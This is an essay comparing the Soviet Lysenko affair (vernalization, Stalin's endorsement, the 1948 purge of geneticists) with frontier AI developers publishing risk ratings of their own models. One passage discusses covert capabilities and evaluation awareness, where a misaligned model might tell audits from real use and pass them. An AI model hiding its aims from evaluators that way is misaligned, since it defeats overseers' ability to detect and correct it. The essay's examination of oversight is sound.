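# Lysenkoism as a precedent for AI safety science: what happens when a ruler or dominant firm endorses a scientific view

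## Background: Lysenko, genetics and AI safety science

Lysenkoism was the biology of the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko and the political campaign that imposed it on Soviet science. Lysenko rejected genetics, claimed that plants pass changes acquired during their lives to their offspring, and promised large and rapid gains in crop yields. Soviet leaders backed him from the 1930s until 1964. His doctrine became official with Stalin's approval in August 1948, and from then on no Soviet biologist could safely criticise it. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) dates the separation of Soviet biology from the rest of world science to that month.

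Scientists often make mistakes, and other scientists normally catch them. The Lysenko episode raises the question of whether a powerful actor can prevent this correction by endorsing one view. The same question now arises about artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that build the most capable AI systems also publish judgements of how dangerous those systems are. If a government or a dominant company endorsed one such judgement, could researchers still show that it was wrong?

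### Heredity and the plant breeder

Genes are the units of heredity that parents pass to their offspring. Mutations are random changes in genes. They arise regardless of what the organism needs, so a hard frost does not make a mutation for frost resistance more likely. When a mutation helps a plant leave more offspring, it becomes more common over the generations. This process is called natural selection. Breeders select deliberately, by choosing which plants will supply next year's seed.

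The rival idea, which is older than genetics, is that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life, so that a wheat plant toughened by cold would give tougher seed. Biologists associate this idea with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and Lysenko accepted it. He denied that genes exist and held that a breeder could change a plant's heredity by "retraining" it. He called his doctrine Michurinist biology after the plant breeder Ivan Michurin, who had recently died. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, Michurin's main ideas had nothing in common with Lysenko's.

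The two accounts lead to different breeding methods. If genetics is right, treating a plant does not improve its descendants, so a breeder must start with varied plants, cross those that carry useful genes, and test and select the descendants for several generations. The need for varied plants is why the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov travelled to about 50 countries to build a seed collection. If plants do pass on acquired characteristics, the breeder can skip most of that work and simply expose an ordinary variety to the right conditions and save the seed. This would be much quicker. Accordingly, in the early 1930s geneticists promised new varieties in four to five years, while Lysenko promised them in two to three.

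The two accounts also make different predictions, which researchers can test in a field trial. They can grow the descendants of treated plants beside those of untreated plants and check whether the two groups differ by more than chance would produce. That check requires statistics, which Lysenko denied had any place in his work.

### What vernalization does to a plant

Lysenko became known for vernalization, a real effect in which chilling moistened seed before sowing makes the plant flower sooner.

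Winter wheat, which farmers sow in autumn, needs a long spell of cold before it will flower promptly. This keeps it from flowering before winter and losing its flowers to frost. *Targets and mechanisms of epigenetic regulation in the temperate cereal vernalisation process* (Daneels, Martinez-Barrales and colleagues, 2025) explains that winter varieties also yield more than spring ones in temperate climates because they grow for longer before making seed. However, a severe winter can kill them in the field. A farmer who chills the seed indoors and sows it in spring avoids that danger, and the crop may ripen in places where the season would otherwise be too short. But the plant also loses some of the long growth that makes winter wheat productive, so trials were needed to show whether the method was worthwhile.

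Lysenko did not discover the effect. John Klippart in the United States and Efim Grachev in Russia had studied it in the 19th century, and Gustav Gassner had studied it in Germany in the early 20th. None of their work had shown an increase in yields.

Biologists can now follow much of the process inside the plant. Before a winter cereal is exposed to cold, chemical marks on the proteins that package its DNA keep a gene called *VRN1* largely switched off. Prolonged cold removes these marks and adds others that switch the gene on. *VRN1* then suppresses *VRN2*, a gene that blocks flowering in wheat and barley. This allows a third gene, *VRN3*, to produce the signal that travels from the leaves to the growing tip and triggers flowering. *VRN1* stays on after the weather warms, but Daneels and colleagues caution that nobody has yet identified which marks keep it on in cereals.

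None of this changes the plant's DNA sequence, and the effect does not pass to its offspring. In winter wheat, according to *Vernalization treatment induces site-specific DNA hypermethylation at the VERNALIZATION-A1 (VRN-A1) locus*, the vernalized state passes from cell to cell as the plant grows but resets in the next sexual generation, so the offspring inherit the need for cold. *Transgenerational inheritance or resetting of stress-induced epigenetic modifications* draws the same distinction for *Arabidopsis*, a small weed used in genetics laboratories.

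In spring wheat, the *VRN1* gene often carries heritable mutations or missing stretches that let it switch on without cold. Chilling winter wheat makes it behave like spring wheat for only one season, so a farmer who wants that behavior every year needs a variety bred for it. Lysenko claimed that chilling could also produce a heritable change, which geneticists of his time knew was false.

Some Russian writers have recently tried to defend Lysenko using epigenetics, the study of lasting changes in gene activity that don't alter the DNA sequence. They have a small point, because plants do sometimes pass such changes to their offspring. But according to *The social construction of the social epigenome and the larger biological context*, the inherited changes have no clear function, and there is no evidence that they help the plant adapt. Lysenko's retraining of plants would be useful to breeders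 only if the changes were adaptive. And in vernalization, his leading example, the changes are erased each generation.

### People and dates

Lysenko came from a Ukrainian peasant family and began his work on cold treatment in the 1920s at a breeding station in Azerbaijan. The station belonged to the plant-breeding institute run by Vavilov, who was then the leading figure in Soviet genetics and at first helped Lysenko. Isai Prezent, the head of the Society of Marxist Biologists, joined Lysenko in 1932 and became the main ideologist of Michurinist biology. Joseph Stalin, who ruled the Soviet Union until his death in 1953, decided the contest by supporting Lysenko. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, also supported Lysenko.

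The main events, which later sections take up in detail, run as follows.

| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1929 | Vavilov becomes president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences, known by its Russian initials as VASKhNIL. In November four plant scientists call vernalization promising and advise thorough testing before wide use. |
| 1935 | Vavilov loses the presidency. Lysenko presents his ideas as a continuation of Michurin's. |
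| 1938 | Lysenko becomes president of VASKhNIL, during Stalin's Great Purge. |
| 1940 | The authorities arrest Vavilov, who dies of starvation in prison in early 1943. Lysenko takes over his Institute of Genetics. |
| 1948 | A VASKhNIL session in Moscow, from 31 July to 7 August, makes Lysenko's biology official. |
| 1955 | More than 300 scientists sign a letter to the Communist Party leadership against Lysenko's dominance. He afterwards loses the VASKhNIL presidency but remains Khrushchev's adviser. |
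| 1964 | The party's Central Committee removes Khrushchev, and Lysenko loses the government's support. |

The Soviet state began supporting Lysenko long before it banned his rivals. The government ordered farms to adopt vernalization in 1931, during an agricultural crisis that led to famine. Yet Soviet biologists continued to teach genetics and criticise Lysenko until 1948, even though many of his opponents died in the purge.

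### Whether an AI system is safe

AI safety science is research into whether AI systems are aligned, what harm they could do and how to prevent it. Alignment means making a system pursue the aims its developers intend; a system that pursues other aims is misaligned. Most concern is about frontier models, the most capable systems at a given time, whose makers are called frontier developers. Developers train these models on huge amounts of data rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so they cannot learn a model's aims by reading its code and have to investigate them.

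The usual tool of AI safety science is the evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A test of ability might check whether a model could help someone make a known chemical weapon. Tests of tendency examine how a model behaves when it has some freedom. For example, the frontier developer Anthropic runs an automated audit that puts its Claude models through thousands of simulated scenarios. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on this audit, and added that the company's alignment testing still has limits.

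Developers collect such results in a system card, a document released with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The company also judged that the model had abilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons but fell short of the level it associates with novel ones. It found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development work.

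These claims about the world could turn out to be false, and Anthropic has already revised one of them. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable general-access model, as "very low". By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gave the rating as "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

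The argument behind the rating takes up more than 60 pages in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment running through their behaviour. A further claim, made with noticeably less confidence, is that the company's safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm if such misalignment does exist.

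Anthropic also lists ways it could be mistaken. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. The models might also have more evaluation awareness than it believes, meaning that they recognise more often that they are being tested. This would undermine behavioural audits, because a misaligned model that could tell an audit from real use might do well on it, just as an aligned model would.

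Informed people disagree about evidence of this kind, some of them publicly. METR, an outside organisation that tests frontier models, examined an earlier Anthropic risk assessment in March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clearly represented but wanted more analysis in places. The blogger thezvi was blunter about the July system card in *Claude Opus 5*. He complained that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated", meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them, and that the company was "going on vibes" instead. How much there is to dispute also depends on what a developer publishes. Thezvi's *GPT 5.5* called OpenAI's system card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

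METR also reviewed the August report, under terms that bear on the comparison with Lysenko. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked solely from Anthropic's own report and that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic allowed their criticism to be published without redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's check.

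### A false theory, an endorsement and a punishment

People use "Lysenkoism" to mean a false theory, a patron's endorsement of it, or the punishment of those who disagreed. All three occurred together in the Soviet case, but they can occur separately.

A false theory can exist without much help from anyone powerful. In the 1940s, some biologists outside the Soviet Union also believed that acquired characteristics could be inherited. In East Germany, where Michurinist biology had little support, Georg Schneider tried to demonstrate this in the axolotl, a kind of salamander. Borinskaya and colleagues describe him as almost the only researcher there who tried. His work was probably a waste of time, but it did no visible damage to genetics.

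Endorsement can also come without punishment, and the endorsed theory can be true. A patron is a person or body whose backing gives a scientific view money, posts or protection. In the 1920s the state was the patron of Soviet genetics. The country's leaders sent telegrams of welcome when more than 2,000 people met in Leningrad in January 1929 for a national congress of geneticists and breeders. This support did not shut out doubters, and Lysenko himself rose through institutions that geneticists ran.

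Trouble starts when a ruler or dominant funder endorses a scientific claim and researchers are penalised for disputing it. Here, "official doctrine" means such a claim, whether true or false. If Stalin had backed genetics in 1948 and dismissed its opponents, Soviet farms would probably have done better, but genetics would still have been an official doctrine, and its mistakes would have been harder to correct. One such mistake was the belief, held by many biologists at the time, that genes were made of protein.

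The comparison with AI depends on whether a view is endorsed and its critics are punished, not on whether the view is false, so it can be made even though nobody can yet say with confidence whether "low" is the right word for the risk from Claude Opus 5.5. A developer that publishes such a rating endorses a view about its own product. The rating would become an official doctrine only if researchers who disputed it were punished, and the published criticisms from METR and others are some evidence against that in this case. Losing a job, a grant or access to the models would count as punishment, although it is much less clear that penalties milder than prison could silence a whole field.

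## How Lysenko won official backing, 1929–1948

Lysenko found his first powerful supporters during a farm crisis that the Soviet government had largely caused. In the late 1920s Stalin sped up industrialization and forced peasants into collective farms. Officials seized grain, droughts worsened the shortages, and people went hungry. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, the authorities now demanded quick results from agricultural scientists.

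Plant breeding could not deliver much on that timetable. Geneticists promised a new variety in four to five years and Lysenko in two to three, but even two to three years was slow for a country short of bread. With vernalization, a farm could treat seed it already had and, if Lysenko was right, harvest more grain the same year.

He had come to the idea through a narrower task. According to *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017), the station in Azerbaijan asked him to introduce beans that farmers could sow in winter and use as animal feed in early spring. This led him to study how temperature affects the timing of plant growth. His supervisor, Nikolai Derevitskii, was a prominent specialist in agricultural statistics, so Lysenko could easily have learned the statistical methods he later rejected.

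In 1929 Lysenko declared that vernalizing seed might raise yields. Soyfer (2001) points out that he made this claim during a long period of drought and famine. The Ukrainian commissar for agriculture, Aleksandr Shlikhter, began promoting vernalization as a miracle technique. In a chapter of the volume edited by deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, Lukas Joos disputes a common view among historians that the Soviet press made Lysenko famous. He argues that the newspapers were repeating the views of officials at the Ukrainian agriculture ministry, who had their own motives for favouring Lysenko.

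That autumn a new plant-breeding institute in Odessa gave Lysenko a laboratory for vernalization. The government was expanding agricultural research so fast that it lacked qualified staff. It had also turned on the older generation of experts, most visibly in the Shakhty Trial of 1928, where prosecutors accused mining engineers of sabotage. Both circumstances helped Lysenko, who was young and came from a peasant family.

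On 11 November 1929 the newspaper *Sel'skokhoziaistvennaya gazeta* published opinions on vernalization from the breeders Petr Lisitsyn and Nikolai Tulaikov, the geneticist Andrei Sapegin and the plant physiologist Nikolai Maksimov. Under pressure from the authorities, the four agreed that the technique was promising, but they advised comprehensive testing before farms adopted it widely. A dry summer can change a wheat yield far more than most seed treatments do, so a fair test needs treated and untreated plots side by side, in several regions and over several seasons. The government ordered immediate adoption in 1931, which left time for two harvests at most.

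The order probably also made later testing harder. A farm that had to vernalize its seed had little reason to leave part of a field untreated for comparison, and its managers reported their results to the state that had given the order.

### The evidence for higher yields

Lysenko relied heavily on questionnaires that collective farms filled in, and the farms had an obvious motive to report success. According to Memorial University's *TD Lysenko (1898–1976)*, he claimed increases in wheat yields of as much as 15% without performing controlled experiments. Without untreated plots for comparison, he could not rule out that a good harvest on a farm that chilled (vernalized) its seed was due to rain, better land or a more competent manager. Before crediting a gain of a few per cent to chilled seed, he also needed to know how much yields differed between plots that had received the same treatment.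 He could have estimated this with statistical analysis, though it would not have fixed the flaws in the questionnaire data.

Other scientists did make the comparison. In 1936 the plant breeder Petr Konstantinov, together with Lisitsyn and the Bulgarian geneticist Doncho Kostov, used trial results from many stations to argue against Lysenko. Huxley's *Revelations in science*, a popular magazine article, reports that Konstantinov had analysed a large body of yield data by 1935 and found a gain of about 4 kg per hectare, a twentieth of what Lysenko had claimed.

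Ordinary wheat yields at the time were 700–800 kg per hectare, so a gain of 4 kg is about half of one per cent, too small for a farmer to notice. Lysenko's figure, roughly 80 kg, would have been a gain of about 11%, which would have been valuable in a country short of food. A popular article is weaker evidence than the trial reports, but the small gain agrees with what researchers before Lysenko had found.

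The treatment also had drawbacks. Huxley lists the labour of preparing the grain, a greater risk of a fungal disease called covered smut, and the need to sow twice as much seed to make up for damaged kernels. Farmers commonly sow 100 kg or more of wheat per hectare, so doubling the rate would use at least another 100 kg. At that rate, a farm would have lost grain overall even if Lysenko's claimed increase of 80 kg had been real.

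By 1935 it was clear that vernalization took too much labor to be practical and could even do harm by reducing the share of seeds that germinated. Lysenko blamed the failures on enemies. Borinskaya and colleagues write that this explanation appealed to Stalin, who had already begun his policies of terror. The state kept promoting Lysenko even though his main technique was failing. He had acquired his own journal, the *Bulletin of Vernalization*, in 1932. In 1935 he joined both VASKhNIL and the Central Executive Committee, nominally the highest organ of the Soviet state, and in 1936 he became director of the Odessa institute.

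### How a plant physiologist became an authority on heredity

Scientists as well as officials helped Lysenko in these years. The historian Nils Roll-Hansen (2013) argues that Lysenko's career could not have begun without his small but genuine contributions to plant physiology. Vavilov saw that vernalization could be useful for crossing plants from different parts of the world, which is often hard because they flower at different times. Vernalization could make them flower together. Vavilov reported on Lysenko's work at the international genetics congress in Ithaca, New York, in 1932.

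According to Roll-Hansen's *A lesson from Lysenkoism?* (2010), Vavilov was still vigorously defending Lysenko in scientific debates in the summer of 1935, partly because the Soviet commissar for agriculture had asked him after the famine of 1932–33 to give Lysenko full assistance. Roll-Hansen writes that Vavilov praised Lysenko's physiology and was critical of his genetics from the start, but hesitated to criticise it in public. He hoped that proper experiments would eventually convince even the political leadership.

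Few politicians could have followed that distinction. In the mid-1930s Lysenko and Isai Prezent extended the work on flowering into a general theory of heredity, Michurinist biology, which denied that genes exist. They also claimed that grafting, in which a grower joins a shoot of one plant to the roots of another, could produce hybrids that passed on characteristics of both plants. Lysenko was now using the reputation he had earned from his work on flowering to support claims about heredity. According to *Epilogue to Lysenko debate* (Roll-Hansen 2010), outsiders saw his claims as having at least as much scientific authority as those of his opponents.

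The two sides met in December 1936 at a week-long VASKhNIL session. Vavilov, Konstantinov, Lisitsyn and others, including the American geneticist Hermann Muller, then working in Moscow, criticised Lysenko's theories and experimental methods in detail. Lysenko's group replied that genetics was foreign, useless and "fascist", pointing to its historical links with eugenics, the attempt to improve human populations by controlling who has children. They also made the more scientific-sounding objection that genetics contradicted Darwin. Times Higher Education's *Why dogma into science won't go* explains that Lysenko thought an unchangeable gene left natural selection with no power.

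Neither side won the debate outright. VASKhNIL gave genetics considerable new funding, but deJong-Lambert and Krementsov conclude that the debate damaged geneticists' authority among their patrons in the party and state, and Lysenko's attack helped persuade the Politburo, the party's highest body, to postpone an international genetics congress planned for Moscow in 1937. Roll-Hansen adds that Lysenko still had wide support from genuine scientists at the 1936 session. So the politicians saw a real division among scientists, even if the better evidence was all on one side.

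Lysenko became president of VASKhNIL in 1938, after the arrest and execution of its previous leaders. Geneticists wrote to the party leadership to request a second debate, which took place in Moscow in October 1939. This time party philosophers judged it. They rebuked Lysenko for using his administrative powers against opponents, but endorsed his criticism of genetics as impractical and contrary to Darwin. He had stopped calling genetics a fascist science because the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Nazi Germany in August.

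### Branching wheat

Lysenko's next great promise was a crop of branching wheat, whose ears have side branches and so can hold much more grain than ordinary ones. In late 1946, during another famine, Stalin personally gave him 200 grams of the seed. Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to grow it as a crop had failed, but he promised to solve the problem in two or three years by "retraining" the plant.

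Lysenko told Stalin that he would reach a grain yield of 15,000 kg per hectare, about 20 times the ordinary 700–800 kg. Even in exceptionally favourable conditions, farms obtained only 2,000 kg.

A large ear is weak evidence for a yield of that size, because a field's yield also depends on how many ears grow on each square metre. Plants with plenty of space may form huge ears, but in a dense field they compete for light, water and nutrients, and the ears shrink. In an article published in November 1947, Lysenko denied that plants of the same species compete with one another. If he had been right, a farmer could have packed the plants together and kept the large ears. The promised yield therefore depended on his theory as well as on the seed, and leading Soviet biologists attacked the theory within weeks of the article.

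The branching wheat was still useful to Lysenko. On the second day of the August 1948 session, the delegates visited his experimental station outside Moscow and saw it growing. His timetable put the new crop between late 1948 and late 1949, and Stalin made Michurinist biology official before anyone could see the promise fail. Branching wheat never became a standard field crop. In 1952 Stavropol erected a sculpture of Stalin and Lysenko, with an ear of branching wheat in Stalin's hand, and demolished it in 1961.

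### Stalin's letter and his edits

Before Stalin intervened, geneticists had reason to think they were recovering. The war had raised the standing of science, and the plant geneticist Anton Zhebrak had gained influence in government. In 1945 he asked British and American colleagues to criticise Lysenko publicly. They responded with more than a dozen reviews and articles, and in 1946 Theodosius Dobzhansky, a Russian-born geneticist in the United States, published a translation of Lysenko's book on heredity so that others could judge it. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov report that this campaign made a serious impression on Soviet officials. But the campaign depended on the wartime alliance. In the summer of 1947 Soviet foreign policy turned to confrontation with the West, and links with British and American scientists became dangerous.

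On 27 October 1947 Lysenko wrote to Stalin. He reported on the branching wheat and other projects, but spent most of the letter asking for help against geneticists. He argued that genetics had no connection with farming and that capitalist countries used it to support eugenics and racism. He wanted administrative measures to promote Michurinist biology in research and teaching.

Stalin wrote back four days later that Michurin's approach was the only scientific one in biology and that those who denied the inheritance of acquired characteristics did not deserve lengthy discussion. He added, "The future belongs to Michurin," and promised the party's support.

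Few people seem to have known about this endorsement. Biologists at Moscow State University criticised Lysenko at conferences in November 1947 and February 1948. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, who headed the science section of the party's Central Committee, told a meeting of party officials that Lysenko was misusing Michurin's methods and trying to suppress other approaches. Zhdanov was the son of one of Stalin's closest lieutenants, and he seems very unlikely to have given this speech if he had read Stalin's letter. According to Siegelbaum's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, Lysenko then wrote to Stalin again, complaining of persecution and offering to resign as president of VASKhNIL.

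Stalin sided with Lysenko. According to an eyewitness account in Marxistarkiv's *Stalin och Lysenko*, he told senior officials that the guilty must be punished as an example. He excused the younger Zhdanov as inexperienced and blamed the elder Zhdanov and another official, Dmitri Shepilov. "We must support Lysenko and crush our own Morganists," he said, using a term for geneticists derived from the name of the American Thomas Hunt Morgan. The younger Zhdanov had to write a letter of repentance.

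Stalin also edited the speech Lysenko was to give in August. He struck out a claim that all science is class-based, and Roll-Hansen reports that he systematically removed the references to "bourgeois science". The edited speech therefore condemned genetics as false everywhere, whereas a reader could have thought "bourgeois" genetics suitable for a capitalist country.

About 700 people attended the session, and Lysenko's speech took up the first day. Some participants still believed that the party would not decide a scientific question, and geneticists defended their views. The newspaper *Pravda* printed the speech on 4 August. Towards the end of the session, Lysenko announced that the party leadership had approved his speech. Nobody had presented a new experiment that settled the dispute, but the opposition collapsed once the scientists learned what Stalin thought.

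### Why the state chose Lysenko

Historians broadly agree on these events but disagree about their causes. One explanation is farm politics, which David Joravsky made central in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970). On this account, leaders who had damaged agriculture needed a quick remedy and supported the man who offered one. Roll-Hansen calls the book outstanding but regards it as the classic Cold War view. Lysenko's supporters gave a similar reason at the time. Morton's *Soviet Science and Agriculture 1948-1953*, a sympathetic account published five years after the session, maintained that scientists had adopted Michurinist biology for "severely practical reasons".

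Farm politics explains the 1931 order well. It doesn't explain as well why the government kept backing Lysenko after 1935, when a government that only wanted grain should have dropped him. He kept its support partly by replacing failed promises with new ones. Borinskaya and colleagues suggest that he also kept it because the authorities needed people to blame for obstructing agriculture after the famine of 1946–47. They could blame geneticists whether or not Lysenko's wheat grew.

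An earlier case also suggests that food shortages were not enough to win a farming technique official backing. Nikolai Demchinskii and Boris Demchinskii, apparently father and son, had promoted a new way of growing cereals in beds as a cure for Russia's recurrent shortages. In the volume edited by deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, Olga Elina compares their technique with vernalization and asks why Russia rejected theirs and adopted Lysenko's. Her comparison points to the role of the scientific community, which helped Lysenko's career, and this fits Vavilov's early support for him. But the Demchinskiis also lacked a state that could order collective farms to adopt their method, so we cannot tell from this case how much of the difference was due to the scientists.

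In *The Practice Criterion and the Rise of Lysenkoism* (1989) and later works, Roll-Hansen traces Lysenko's rise to the standard of proof in Soviet institutions. Under this standard, the "practice criterion of truth", the best test of a theory was its contribution to short-term economic growth. He argues that many scientists accepted it and so weakened their own independence before Stalin intervened. This standard would explain why the judges of 1939 treated the supposed uselessness of genetics as a scientific fault.

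Vernalization failed in practice, so a strict practice criterion should have discredited Lysenko once Konstantinov had reported his 4 kg result. Roll-Hansen answers that politicians decided what counted as practical success. This is persuasive, but it changes the explanation, because it means the damage came more from letting the people who had ordered vernalization judge whether it worked than from asking whether a theory was useful. An explanation based on the practice criterion also gives too little weight to fear, at least after 1936, since scientists who stayed silent may have been trying to stay alive.

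Marxist ideology is the most familiar explanation for Lysenko's official backing, but it seems to explain only part of it. Lysenko's side called genetics "idealist", a serious charge in a state whose official philosophy held that everything is material, and his peasant background suited a government that wanted to replace the old educated class. But Marxism did not clearly favour either side. The state had supported genetics in the 1920s, and geneticists could argue that genes were material. Stalin's removal of "bourgeois science" from Lysenko's 1948 speech also suggests that he did not judge theories simply by class, though the published version still divided biology into materialist and idealist camps. Roll-Hansen thinks it plausible that the leaders sincerely believed Lysenko was right and expected the rest of the world to agree eventually. Stalin's personal belief in the inheritance of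 acquired characteristics may have mattered more than Marxist theory.

Nikolai Krementsov, a historian of Soviet science, puts more weight on patronage and the Cold War. Both camps courted powerful officials and presented their work in whatever terms those officials currently favoured. For example, Lysenko's references to fascism disappeared in 1939, and the geneticists made use of Western allies in 1945. This account explains the timing of Lysenko's 1948 victory better than the others, because the geneticists' foreign friends went from an asset to a liability in the summer of 1947. But it is incomplete, because Stalin had given Lysenko the branching wheat in late 1946, before that change, and Borinskaya and colleagues reject the common belief that geneticists had almost won.

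The party also intervened in disputes in philosophy, linguistics, physiology and political economy between 1947 and 1951. Siegelbaum notes that the experts could not know in advance which faction the party would choose, and that the results were less clear-cut than in biology. Lysenko had an advantage that most scientists in such a dispute would have lacked, because he had written to Stalin beforehand and Stalin had replied.

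## How geneticists were silenced, 1936–1952

For more than a decade, Soviet geneticists kept arguing with Lysenko in public while the state arrested and killed their colleagues. In April 1937, during Stalin's Great Purge, Lysenko complained to the governing board of VASKhNIL, the Soviet agricultural academy, that the academy's leaders gave his work too little support. Soon afterwards the state shot the academy's president, A. I. Muralov, and two of his deputies. Borinskaya and colleagues report that it shot 12 of the academy's 52 academicians on false charges between 1936 and 1938.

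Human geneticists were also in danger, partly because their field was linked to eugenics. Harper (2017), in *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, describes how the authorities abruptly closed Moscow's Institute of Medical Genetics early in 1937 and later shot its director, Solomon Levit. Harper thinks Hermann Muller made things worse in 1936 by sending Stalin a book he had written praising eugenics, hoping the Soviet system would adopt it. Stalin had the book translated and was appalled. His reaction may have hurt Levit's institute, but it explains much less about the deaths at VASKhNIL, an agricultural academy.

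### Vavilov and his institute

In March 1939 Vavilov, who still ran his plant-breeding institute, told a meeting there, "We shall go to the pyre, we shall burn," and said he could not give up a fact just because people in high posts wanted him to. Three months later Lysenko and Prezent complained about him to Viacheslav Molotov, the head of the Soviet government. They called his public remarks anti-Soviet and accused him of trying to create the impression that the state persecuted science, thereby treating a geneticist's protest against persecution as a further offence.

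According to Borinskaya and colleagues, the complaint prompted Vavilov's arrest, but the police waited about a year, so it may not have been the only cause. They arrested him in 1940 during an expedition, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943.

Vavilov's successor at the institute, Iohann Eichfeld, was a former student who had sided with Lysenko. He dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers. At least 10 of the institute's leading researchers were shot or died in prison, 12 more spent many years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs. By comparison, Borinskaya and colleagues cite figures of two biologists murdered and 39 dismissed on political or racial grounds in all of Nazi Germany.

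Harper writes that these events left Russian genetics almost non-existent for the next 25 years. This seems roughly right for human genetics but too sweeping for the rest of the field, which survived until 1948. After the war, biologists sent the party's Central Committee many letters about Lysenko's intolerance of criticism. In December 1945 the leaders of the Academy of Sciences, the country's senior scientific body, objected to his election to its Presidium, or governing board, because of his poor scientific reputation. In November 1947 four biologists attacked his article on plant competition: Ivan Schmalhausen, Aleksandr Formozov, Dmitrii Sabinin and Sergei Iudentsev, the dean of biology at Moscow State University.

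People who had lived through the arrests kept arguing, probably in part because the state had not yet told scientists which theory of heredity they must accept. The charges against the victims were political, and the party philosophers who judged the 1939 debate had even rebuked Lysenko for misusing his powers. A careful geneticist could hope to survive by sounding loyal and keeping to the science.

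### The August 1948 session

Lysenko and his supporters prepared the VASKhNIL session of August 1948 in secret and did not notify many of his opponents in the academy. In July the government had appointed 35 new full members without the usual election. According to VASKhNIL's official record of the session, *О положении в биологической науке* (1948), 47 full members took part. If all the new members attended, they made up about three-quarters of that group.

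Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. This is weak evidence of what Soviet biologists thought, because the organisers had largely chosen who attended. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, most geneticists and agronomists opposed Lysenko.

The eight mostly asked for permission to continue their work, and avoided belittling the supposed achievements of Michurinist biology. Anton Zhebrak and Sos Alichanian warned that a ban on genetics would damage agriculture. Boris Zavadovskii pointed out that geneticists had developed wheat and rye varieties that farms had sown on millions of hectares. Joseph Rapoport, who studied how chemicals cause mutations, argued that his methods could speed up breeding and that biologists were close to understanding what genes are. Lysenko's supporters called the geneticists "fly breeders", because many of them worked on fruit flies, and said their subject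 was hostile to practice.

One exchange came close to an ordinary scientific test. The botanist Petr Zhukovskii doubted Lysenko's claim that grafting could change a plant's heredity, but had promised to reconsider if Lysenko showed him a hybrid made by grafting. Lysenko brought tomatoes to his closing speech, which appears in English as *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948). The experimenters had grafted a shoot from a variety with yellow fruit and deeply cut leaves onto one with red fruit and potato-like leaves, then sowed seed from the red variety's fruit. Most of the new plants resembled the red variety, but six had cut leaves, and several of those had yellow fruit.

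Zhukovskii had suggested that stray pollen might explain such results. Lysenko replied that an accidental cross between the two varieties would have produced red fruit in the first generation, not yellow. This was reasonable, but it did not rule out other mistakes. A plant with cut leaves and yellow fruit looks just like the yellow variety, so a few seeds from the wrong fruit could explain the yellow result. Accidental crosses could explain any of the six that had red fruit. Other researchers could have settled this by repeating the experiment with bags over the flowers and careful labels on the seed.

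Lysenko began his closing speech at the August 1948 session of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences by answering a written question about the party's attitude to his report. He told the delegates that "the Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it", and they stood and applauded. When he later turned to his claims about tomatoes, anyone who questioned them would also have been questioning the party.

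Three of the eight defenders of genetics recanted at once. One of them, Zhukovskii, explained himself in a short statement, *Recantation* (1948). He described a sleepless night, praised the unity of the session and promised to fight for Michurinist biology and protect Lysenko's prestige. He asked the delegates to believe that he was not acting out of cowardice. He cited no experiment as a reason for changing his mind. He said he still believed in competition within species, so he still disagreed with Lysenko on one of the main points in dispute.

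Zhukovskii also insisted that he had made his decision before he knew that *Pravda* would print Yuri Zhdanov's letter of repentance to Stalin that day. In the letter, Zhdanov called himself "an ardent Michurinist" and blamed his errors on inexperience (Zhdanov, 1948, *Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee*). He had dated it 10 July, four weeks before *Pravda* published it on the last day of the session.

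Zhebrak recanted soon afterwards. TIME's *Dear Teacher* quoted his explanation to *Pravda* that, as a party member, he could not keep "views which have been recognized as erroneous by the Central Committee". He did not say that Lysenko's evidence had persuaded him.

The other defenders recanted later, except for Rapoport, who refused to admit any mistakes. The party expelled him, which people at the time considered a harsher punishment than losing a job. He did not return to science for another ten years.

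### The orders that followed

Biologists learned from the session what they had to say, but most of them worked in universities and institutes that still employed geneticists. The party's Central Committee began to deal with these institutions on 9 August, two days after the session closed.

Vasilii Nemchinov, the head of the Timiriazev Agricultural Academy in Moscow, was one of the first to lose his post. He was a statistician and had defended his colleagues at the session, where Lysenko made the audience laugh at him for finding the chromosome theory easy to understand. One of Lysenko's supporters replaced Nemchinov. The academy also dismissed Zhebrak and Petr Konstantinov, the breeder who had used yield data against Lysenko in the 1930s. Lysenko took over its department of genetics and breeding. At Moscow State University, Prezent replaced Iudentsev as head of biology, and Schmalhausen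 lost his department. Iudentsev and Schmalhausen had both criticised Lysenko the previous November.

On 23 August the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, extended the purge to the whole country. He ordered the dismissal of teachers who had actively fought Michurinist biology and had failed to educate students in its spirit. Officials had two months to review every university biology department. Kaftanov told university heads to reorganise teaching and research around Lysenko's doctrine and to eliminate genetics. Biology teachers now had to teach Michurinist biology, so they could no longer stay out of trouble just by avoiding the subject.

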